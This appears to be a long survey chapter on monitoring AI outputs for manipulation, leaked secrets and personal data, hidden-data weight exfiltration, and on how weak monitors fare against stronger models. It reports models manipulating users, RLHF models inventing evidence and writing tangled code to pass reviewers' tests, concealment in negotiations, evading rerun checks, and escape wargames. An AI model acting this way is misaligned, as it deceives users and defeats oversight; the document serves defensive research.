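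Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The judge's scores on the clear examples imply a false positive rate of nearly 5%, so some of the 8.8% may be false positives.

Any such list is incomplete, and this one omits flattery, for example. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 strategies in 1,000 simulated conversations but acknowledges that judging covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation. A longer list doesn't remove that subjectivity.

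Small models can learn to detect manipulation about as well as large ones, partly because the large ones are poor at it. Gao and colleagues tested models on the dialogues where all three labellers agreed, which excludes the most disputed cases. About 70% of these dialogues are manipulative, so a monitor that flagged every dialogue would be right about 70% of the time. The false positive rates below follow from the published scores.

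| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | – | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Chat | undisclosed | 71% | 95% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 71% | 94% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | 63% | 71% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 3 billion | 78% | 95% | 62% |
| MiniCPM3, trained for the task | 4 billion | 80% | 90% | 43% |
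| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained for the task | 3.8 billion | 81% | 83% | 23% |

GPT-5 Chat did barely better than a checker that flags everything. The small models improved a lot with training, as did small models that check whether claims are grounded. On a second set of dialogues, taken from films, a trained model with only half a billion parameters got 73.2% right, and GPT-5 Chat got 72.6%. Newer large models may do better, especially with clearer instructions about what to count as manipulation.

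None of these results is good enough for checking ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, the trained Phi model would catch about 8 of the 10 manipulative conversations in every 10,000, but it would also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. The dialogues are also between people, and an AI system may manipulate in other ways.

A more basic problem is that a checker who finds a tactic still knows little about whether it worked. In the conversations Akbulut and colleagues studied, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons, but they don't support simply counting tactics.

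Shen and colleagues tested this more directly. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects like money and relationships. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something, and people rated a related belief before and after. They scored the conversations using the instructions from four existing detectors of manipulation or persuasion. The scores didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. The detectors could still have correctly identified process harm, since a clumsy guilt trip is manipulative even if it fails. But an operator who can review only a few flagged conversations would want to see the ones that did damage, and these scores wouldn't identify them.

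### Measuring changed minds

The only direct way to find out whether a message changes minds is to show it to people. A randomised trial assigns people at random to read the message or not, so a difference between the two groups afterwards is probably due to the message.

Suppose half of people would normally choose the premium plan, and the operator wants to know if a message raises this to 53%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

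n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With 0.50 and 0.53, this gives 7.84 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 4,350. In round numbers, that is 4,400 people in each group and 8,800 in all. Detecting a shift of one point would take about nine times as many.

Writing the message takes one call to a model. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talked to the assistant for nine minutes on average. If each person in the group that sees the message also did so for nine minutes, that group alone would spend about 660 hours in conversation. Checking therefore takes far more time than producing, the reverse of what people hope for from a monitor.

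Better measurement reduces the number of people needed. If people rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after seeing a message, and the second ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points after adjusting for the first, detecting an average shift of three points takes only about 700 people per group. That is still far too many to check a single message, and the producer has to wait for the result.

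Trials are more useful for testing a producer than for checking its outputs. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine trials, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants either read a set of one-sided cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and in some cases instructions to manipulate. Afterwards they could act on their opinions, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment.

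The model was generally more effective than the cards on finance and public policy, but much less so on health. Telling it to manipulate people made it use far more of the tactics, but made no significant difference to most outcomes. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. An operator can't safely assume that the results of a trial of financial advice in Britain apply to health advice, or to India.

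A trial also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. If an assistant persuades smokers to quit by giving them accurate information, the trial will show a large effect. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". And researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on participants to see whether a model can cause it.

Simulated readers would be much cheaper than real ones. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether models could predict what persuades people, using an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. They gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and asked whether each reply would have changed the poster's mind. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 the most accurate, while guessing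 would give 50%. Some replies may have failed only because the poster never read them, which no model could have known. Still, the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so asking several of them wouldn't fix the problem.

Shen and colleagues got somewhat better results from models that read whole conversations and predicted how far the person's belief had moved. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shift, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. That may be enough to choose which conversations to review first, but not to decide whether a particular user was manipulated.

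### Patterns across many conversations

Some manipulation shows up only when a monitor compares conversations. Suppose an assistant recommends the premium plan to 40% of ordinary customers and 70% of those who mention being lonely or confused. Each recommendation may be defensible on its own, but the difference is obvious across a thousand conversations of each kind. A simple program can measure it once a model has sorted the customers. The operator still has to find out why, since people who are confused by their bills may need a different plan.

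Counting works best when each label is narrow. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes how people and a model labelled messages from conversations in which users' false beliefs escalated. The human labellers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61, and the model agreed with the human majority at 0.57. The model's precision varied between labels. People confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

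In the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, the assistant had emphatically endorsed stories of persecution. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of such conversations daily.

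For privacy reasons, the researchers could look only at single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. If an assistant gradually cut a user off from friends over several months, that user might not appear in the figures. An operator with permission to link a user's conversations could look for this, though doing so would reduce the user's privacy.

Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than usual. Complaints and low ratings are therefore a poor way to detect these risks, and may even mislead a developer who trains a model on them.

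### Training that teaches a model to convince

The clearest early evidence that this can happen comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to win human approval, makes the model more correct or just more convincing. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs. Nobody told either model to mislead anyone.

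The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The table shows how often these judges accepted work that was wrong.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct. One model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The other learned to write tangled programs that passed the few tests a reviewer was likely to try. Its training rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because passing them predicted human approval fairly well.

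The judges had only three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and the models had about seven billion parameters. People with more time would presumably have made fewer mistakes. The models misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded them for being correct. So the problem comes from rewarding approval, and a developer who trains a producer to satisfy a monitor could run into it too.

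Wen and colleagues also tried a probe similar to one that had been nearly perfect (AUROC 0.99) at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own models, it was hardly better than guessing. A monitor that does well on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that nobody intended.

Using expert reviewers may not solve the problem either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Persuading others is a different skill from resisting persuasion, but the result still makes it risky to assume that a trained person will be immune.

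### A small monitor in a car sale

A monitor may not have to judge the persuasion if it knows what the persuader is hiding. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents negotiating over a used car. The seller asked $12,600 for a car with a failing transmission that would cost about $6,000 to replace, and it had instructions to keep the fault secret. The buyer knew only the mileage and the usual market price.

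After each message from the seller, a monitor with two billion parameters compared it with the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer if the two conflicted. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of models. When a buyer with 27 billion parameters faced a seller with 235 billion, the buyer walked away about 8% of the time without the monitor and 41% with it.

The researchers reviewed 60 of the monitor's warnings and judged 50 of them correct, a precision of 83%. Precision was 90% and 95% for the two larger kinds of seller and 65% for the smallest, which often became confused about its role. High precision was easier to reach because every seller had been told to hide the fault. Without honest sellers, the experiment couldn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm about one. The researchers also didn't measure recall. The monitor flagged the largest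 sellers less often than the smallest, which could mean that the largest concealed less, that they concealed more skilfully, or that the smallest triggered more false alarms.

The warnings also didn't help every buyer. When the buyer was as small as the monitor and the seller was the largest Qwen model, the buyer had the information it needed but couldn't resist the seller's persuasion, and it still accepted a deal more than half the time. Telling the seller about the monitor didn't stop the concealment. In the one pairing tested, the number of warnings rose from 103 to 109, although buyers walked away more often.

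The monitor's job was close to checking a grounded claim, since the seller stated the fault in its reasoning and denied it in its message. This is encouraging for a company that monitors its own sales assistant, but a customer's monitor could rarely read the seller's reasoning and would have to judge from the message alone.

### What is cheap to catch

A good deal of manipulation is crude, and a small monitor can handle much of it. A program that can look up the number of seats can easily check the claim "Only two seats left at this price." An operator can forbid its assistant to mention deadlines that aren't in the booking system, or to tell customers that they will disappoint it by leaving. A monitor can then check for breaches without a general definition of manipulation. It will miss subtler manipulation, but a business whose assistant learned to manipulate by accident probably has plenty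 of crude cases to fix first.

False claims are also a useful warning sign, even if they aren't what persuades people. In the UK experiments, the most persuasive conversations had about seven times as many false claims as the average conversation. Six false claims in one conversation would be a good reason for a monitor to send it to a person, regardless of how the monitor rated the rhetoric.

An operator can test how easily rhetoric sways a machine judge. The operator takes 200 wrong answers, has another model rewrite each one with flattery, confident language or an emotional appeal, and confirms that the answers themselves haven't changed. If the judge flags 180 of the originals but only 140 of the rewritten versions, the rhetoric has reduced its recall from 90% to 70%. The operator can repeat the test on another judge the same afternoon. The test is harder to run on human reviewers, who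 would remember the answers and cost far more.

Such a test is worth running because models differ so much in how easily they are persuaded. In the forum experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the arguments that had failed to persuade the person they were addressed to, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 27%. Chen and colleagues also found that all eight models became harder to persuade when told to judge as outside observers instead of playing the person who had posted. But a judge that resists everything isn't much use, and GLM-4.7 also rejected about 62% of the arguments that had persuaded the person.

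## Checking for leaked data

It is easier to tell whether a reply contains a password than whether a sales message is manipulative, since a message can manipulate someone without saying anything false. If the operator knows the password, a simple program can search every reply for it. Other leaks are much harder to find. An assistant may mention a customer's illness to the wrong colleague, or a compromised server may hide stolen data in ordinary-looking sentences.

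| Kind of leak | Does a bad output have a short witness? | Is the harm visible in the text? | Does the checker need knowledge it lacks? | Is anyone hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known secrets, such as passwords | Yes, the secret itself | Yes, unless someone disguises it | No, the operator has a list | Sometimes |
| Personal data of a recognisable form, such as phone numbers | Usually, the number and the words that identify it | Mostly, though a bare number can be ambiguous | A little, such as foreign formats | Usually not |
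| Information that is acceptable in one setting and a breach in another | Only if people agree on the norms | No, the same sentence can be either | Yes, who will read it, why, and what the norms are | Usually not |
| Data hidden in innocent-looking text | Yes, but only for someone who can decode it | No | Yes, the means of decoding it | Always |

### Secrets that the operator can list

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared every reply with a list of known secrets let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Every other defence in the study eventually failed. Some attacks posed as someone in authority or presented the request as a coding task, which can get a model to reveal a secret but doesn't affect a program that compares strings.

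A disguised password can still get through. The program can undo common disguises, such as reversed letters or added hyphens, before comparing, but an attacker can ask for one the operator didn't think of. Confidential documents are harder to protect than keys because a translated or reworded passage may share no exact wording with the original, as *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

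A program can detect leaks much more accurately if it has the secret itself. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained language models to memorise 16-character codes and then tried to extract them. A detector given only the codes' length and possible characters flagged 11,400 outputs. Of these, 6,426 contained the right code and 4,974 contained some other string of the same form, so its precision was 56%. A program given the right code could have rejected all 4,974 false matches.

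The monitor can check for leaked secrets without storing them in readable form. For a long random key, the operator can store a hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to turn back into it. The monitor then hashes each string of the right length in a reply and looks for a match.

### Secrets that nobody has listed

Large companies rarely have a complete list of their keys, so they also use scanners that look for strings formatted like keys. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on code that one organisation's web applications send to every visitor's browser. Claude Opus 4.7 and a human analyst had found 194 passwords, keys and other credentials in the code. The table shows five of the scanners.

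| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 36.6% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 32.5% | 4.3% |
| Titus | 20.6% | 78.4% |
| Nuclei | 3.6% | 100% |

SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms, largely because this kind of code is full of harmless random-looking strings, such as labels for its own parts. The low recall came mostly from unfamiliar formats. For example, the code contained 54 subscription keys for a Microsoft service, each a plain string of 32 characters, and seven of the nine scanners had no rule for them and found none. SecretSifter found all 54, but Gorijala discloses a conflict of interest as a developer, apparently of that tool. The code also came from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's services.

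A small language model can help by reading the code around each candidate. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained to distinguish real secrets from harmless strings. On 3,000 candidates, half of them real, its F1 score was 98.5 out of 100. However, the candidates came from pattern matching, so the score doesn't count secrets that the patterns missed.

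Duplicates in the data can also inflate the scores of tools that detect secrets in code. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) found that 69% of the 97,479 candidate secrets in a widely used collection were surrounded by code identical to that around at least one other candidate. The same code can therefore appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers tested only on code without near-copies elsewhere in the collection, recall fell from 98% to 92% for GraphCodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code, and from 86% to 56% for a simpler statistical method.

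OpenAI has released a small model for detecting both secrets and personal data. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, and can run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 75% on a collection of code containing credentials. Like the scanners, the model can miss new kinds of credential. It can also mistake harmless random strings and sample passwords for real credentials.

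### Personal data with a recognisable form

Many kinds of personal data follow a fixed pattern. A US Social Security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, and an email address has an @ sign. But people don't always write them that way, which makes them harder to detect. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared detectors on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typing errors, abbreviations or missing punctuation. The detectors included Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that relies mainly on patterns for numbers and on a small language model for names and places, and Qwen2.5-3B, a general language model with three billion parameters.

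| Recall | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen2.5-3B, tidy text | Qwen2.5-3B, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Phone numbers | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card numbers | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Place names | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

Presidio missed card numbers with unusual spacing and addresses like "eugenewalker at example dot com". The test overstated Qwen's failures. Qwen often labelled a card number as a Social Security number, or included a town in a longer street address, and the test counted both as misses, though a program that blacks out everything Qwen finds would still have removed them. But on 14 of the messy texts, Qwen's answer was too garbled for a program to read. The texts were also artificial, with invented town names that neither system could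 have seen before.

Small models trained specifically to tag personal data do better. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained one with 141 million parameters on 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. They set its thresholds so that, for each kind of data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations with a chatbot. At those thresholds, it found 92% of the Social Security numbers in a multilingual test, while an NVIDIA tagger three times its size found 49%. Doubling the size of their tagger improved average recall by less than a percentage point.

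There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the tagger. It covers 12 kinds of data, so a 0.1% limit on false flags for each kind still allows false flags on up to 1.2% of conversations. It is also much weaker in some languages. Its recall on card, Social Security and tax numbers was 100% in English but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

The scores also depend on what counts as personal data. One dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel all the data under stricter written definitions. Their tagger's recall on Social Security numbers is 92% by the new labels but 24% by the original ones. Two larger models judged a sample of the disputed labels and chose the new ones in about 70% of cases, so bad labels probably explain much of the low figure, but not all of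 it.

Detectors need context because many numbers look alike. De Bourcy and colleagues tested OpenAI's tagger on short sentences and found that its recall on phone numbers was 92% when words like "my home landline number" came just before the number, 57% when they came after it, and 32% when they were missing. Across all kinds of personal data, recall was 67% when digits were spelled out as words and 63% when the text contained odd spaces. The tagger also did poorly when someone announced that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that four widely used detectors found between 70% and 97% of Social Security numbers on scanned documents. They missed some partly because a column heading can be far above the number it describes.

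In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), fixed rules had F1 scores between 95 and 100 on rigid formats such as email addresses and bank cards. Precision can be poor where harmless numbers are common. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), one version of Presidio had a recall of 75% but a precision of only 25% on tutoring transcripts. Strict scoring lowers the figures further. Presidio had an F1 score of only 14 on *PIIBench* (2026), which requires the exact start, end and type of each item and includes things that Presidio doesn't look for, such as the names of organisations.

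Operators can make a tagger more accurate by training it on their own data. On a set of legal and medical questions, OpenAI's tagger initially had 80% recall and 41% precision. Its precision was low partly because the set counts only information about the person asking. After it was trained on a tenth of the available examples, both figures rose to 96%.

### The right information in the wrong place

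A receptionist may tell a patient's doctor about a test result but not the patient's employer, even in the same words. Telling the employer violates what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, which means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover who may receive the information, in what form and for what purpose (*Capable but Careless*, 2026), so sending sensitive text isn't a violation in itself.

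Suppose Priya tells the personnel department about an operation so that she can arrange leave. An assistant then writes to her team: "Priya is away until 14 March, recovering from surgery." A tagger that looks for names and dates would flag her name and the return date, which are harmless, but miss the mention of surgery. To judge the message properly, a monitor needs information about who will read it, why Priya mentioned the operation, and what colleagues may normally learn about each other's health. The operator can supply the first two, but the third is a matter of judgment, and people in different workplaces may disagree about it.

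*Capable but Careless* introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark for AI agents that operate several applications on a user's behalf. To succeed, an agent has to pass on some information while withholding information that is inappropriate for the setting. Nobody is attacking the agent, so any leak is its own misjudgment. An older benchmark, PrivacyLens, has 493 scenarios drawn from privacy laws, research and ordinary people's norms. A model fails a scenario if its final action, such as sending an email, shares something the recipient shouldn't have. Using PrivacyLens, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training on harmless material can break a model's ability to respect privacy norms.

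Models may be better at judging disclosures than at avoiding them. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describe earlier work in which models recognised privacy norms when asked but broke them when carrying out a task. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a monitor only has to judge. But *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that small variations can change a model's verdict. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more willing to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. A monitor that infers the norms from the conversation might make the same mistake.

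*PrivacyAlign* criticises tests for leaked data that list the sensitive strings in advance and check whether any appear in the output. Such a list might include "recovering from surgery" but not "back on her feet by March". Another benchmark takes its cases from court decisions and uses the judge's ruling as the right answer. This gives the labels more authority, but most everyday disclosures never reach a court.

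An operator can avoid some of these judgments by writing the norms down. For example, a small monitor can probably apply the rule "Messages to colleagues may give the dates of an absence but not the reason" if it knows who the recipients are. *Privacy Conductor* mentions a similar effort to turn the regulations under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, into a checklist for models. Such rules handle common situations well, but no list will cover every combination of person, recipient and purpose.

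### Memorised training text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. The developer can check for this by searching the training data for each run of, say, 50 words in a reply. The search is fast with a suitable index and requires no understanding of the text. It will also flag famous quotations and standard legal wording, which the developer can exclude.

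Anyone without access to the training data can only check for texts they already have. A publisher can test a model on its own books by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the exact words of the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this method. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to extract the text of fourteen books from four commercial models. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a text, since extraction finds only part of what a model has memorised.

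Leaks of private text are even harder to check. If a model gives a phone number for a stranger, an outsider usually can't tell whether the number comes from the training data or the model made it up. A small monitor can detect the phone number but can't determine its source.

Even the developer may find it hard to establish that a model will never reveal something it has memorised, because this must hold for every possible prompt. Feng and Stiller prove that in general this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. They also measured how easily a limited test can miss a leak. They trained models to memorise secret codes and then to refuse to reveal them, and tried 4,096 differently worded requests for each code. In 30 combinations of a model and a code, at least one request worked. A developer who tried a random 256 of the requests would have missed every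 leak in about 41% of those combinations, on average. If only one of the 4,096 requests works, 256 random attempts will miss it 94% of the time.

### Data hidden in ordinary text

Under standard assumptions, cryptography makes it possible to hide data in text that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from ordinary text. A stronger monitor therefore doesn't solve the problem if it only reads the output. The operator can still limit how much output leaves the system.

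Suppose an attacker controls a server that holds a one-terabyte file, such as the weights of a large model (the numbers needed to run a copy). The file contains 8 × 10^12 bits. If the attacker can hide one bit in each token and the server sends a billion tokens a day, stealing the file takes about 8,000 days, or 22 years. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key takes only 256 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs.

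The limit protects the file less well when traffic is heavy. At about four bytes per token, a provider that sends a terabyte of text a day sends roughly 250 billion tokens. If each token carried one hidden bit, the whole file would leak in 32 days. Such a provider can't cut its traffic without turning customers away, so it has to reduce the number of bits an attacker can hide in each token.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking replies for hidden data by repeating the computation. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should produce almost the same reply. The provider logs all three with each reply, and a trusted server reruns a random sample. If an attacker has changed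 words to carry hidden data, the two versions will differ.

The trusted server can do this faster than the original server wrote the reply, because it already has the complete text and can work out in a single pass what each token should have been, instead of producing the tokens one after another. Rinberg and colleagues put the typical speedup at three to ten times.

Honest replies don't match perfectly either, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. An attacker can hide some data among these differences. For one open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check leaves an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

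A monitor can't simply raise an alarm at every mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest mismatches in four open models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but between 41% and 87% of replies contained at least one mismatch. Their method therefore combines weak evidence from many replies. It starts with a score of 1 and after each reply multiplies it by

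E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts.

Suppose q, the expected share of suspicious replies, is 0.2 and λ is 1. A suspicious reply multiplies the score by 1.8, and any other reply multiplies it by 0.8. If 20% of replies are suspicious, the average factor is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If an attack increases the share to 50%, the score grows by about 20% per reply. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm when the score passes 200, which takes about 29 replies at that rate. With this threshold, the chance that honest traffic ever triggers the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as the traffic stays similar to the replies they used to estimate q. They run seven versions with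 different definitions of "suspicious" and average the scores.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, this method detected every simulated attack, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data more carefully but would send less of it. On one model, such an attacker could send about 0.03 bits per token without being detected within 250 replies. At that rate, sending the one-terabyte file would take about 730 years at a billion tokens a day, while sending the 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 replies of the length in the experiment.

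Re-running the computation is reliable only if the attacker doesn't control the trusted server, the logs or the choice of which replies to rerun. Even then, it shows only that the server ran the right model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no defence if revealing the data is part of the model's normal behaviour. If a producer has itself learned to hide information in its wording, the trusted server will reproduce that wording and the check will pass. A limit on total output would still slow the theft of a large file, but it can't protect something as short as a key, so the operator has to keep keys where the producer can't read them.

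## Choosing how strong the monitor must be

Among the better checkers of grounded claims, larger models did little better than smaller ones, but larger Claude models found far more planted backdoors than smaller ones. How much weaker a monitor can be than the producer therefore depends on the task. It also depends on the producer, since a stronger one may make its bad outputs harder to spot.

### Rating monitors against their opponents

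Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap by having language models play games against each other. A "Guard", usually the weaker model, tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. The researchers rated the players with Elo, the system that chess uses. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

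1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games. One that is 200 points behind wins about 24%, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%.

In each game, a model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. A Guard that is 400 points behind its opponent in general rating may be less or further behind in a particular game, so it won't necessarily win one game in eleven.

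Engels and colleagues describe the relation between general ability and skill at a game with three straight lines. Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play, like a toddler at chess, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises steadily with general ability. If the slope is 0.5, for example, 400 more points of general ability add 200 points in the game. The rating eventually levels off when there is no room left to improve, as with perfect play in tic-tac-toe.

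| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a program with a hidden fault | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
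| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a story told by a third model | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance that a chain of overseers succeeds, not the chance that one Guard beats one Houdini. In the chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain spans a gap of 400 points in general ability. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues used whatever number of steps gave the best overall chance, which was sometimes just one.

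Suppose a game favours Guards by 400 points when the two players have equal general ability, and both slopes are 1. A single step across a 400-point gap in general ability then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each, so it has a 76% chance of winning each step and a 58% chance of winning both. Four steps are worse than two, at 52%, because there are more chances to fail. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed less than 6% of the time. A chain of steps therefore helps only where checking already has an advantage.

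The four percentages do not predict how often real oversight would work. Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The figure for backdoor code seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models that played, because even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. In the wargames, one model role-played an AI that chose to escape, and another model judged whether the escape succeeded. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a bad model that gets past the first Guard would presumably be a bad Guard in the next step.

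The finding about backdoors is more useful for choosing a monitor. To win, a Houdini had to write a program that passed the original tests, gave a wrong answer on an input it chose, and did not look suspicious to the Guard. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors did not escape notice more often. This shows that an attacker's general ability doesn't automatically make its work harder to detect, although the programs were short, the models dated from early 2025 or before, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

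### Judging what a model can't produce

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take a very large search, but checking a proposed route only requires looking up each link. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained versions of a model with one billion parameters to score correct routes higher than incorrect ones. One version, which had a separate output for the score, chose correctly between two new routes 98.0% of the time. Another, which calculated the score from the probabilities it gave to the words of each route, was right 99.3% of the time. This second version could also write routes, but it never produced a correct one.

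This is possible because the second version's score measures how much training has changed a route's probability. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, and lowers the probability of an incorrect one. The model now ranks the two correctly, but it would still almost never write the correct one.

The experiment is a very clear example of a generation-verification gap. It is also an easy case for the checker, which always received the complete witness, unlike a monitor looking for a planted backdoor.

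Checking a mathematical proof is harder, because a step can look reasonable and still not follow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours judging 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and each model then judged its own. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the producer.

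That comparison favors checkers more than it seems to. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, a checker that approves all ten without checking them judges 60% correctly, which matches the producer's success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 did approve the great majority of steps. Balanced accuracy is a better measure because approving everything scores only 50%.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy on single steps |
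|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 75.2% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 86.5% |

The weakest checkers approved nearly every step. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a model checking proofs needs a fair amount of the producer's ability. But size is a poor measure of that ability. The smaller gpt-oss model did better than a Qwen3 model more than ten times as large, and among the Qwen3 models, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters brought no improvement.

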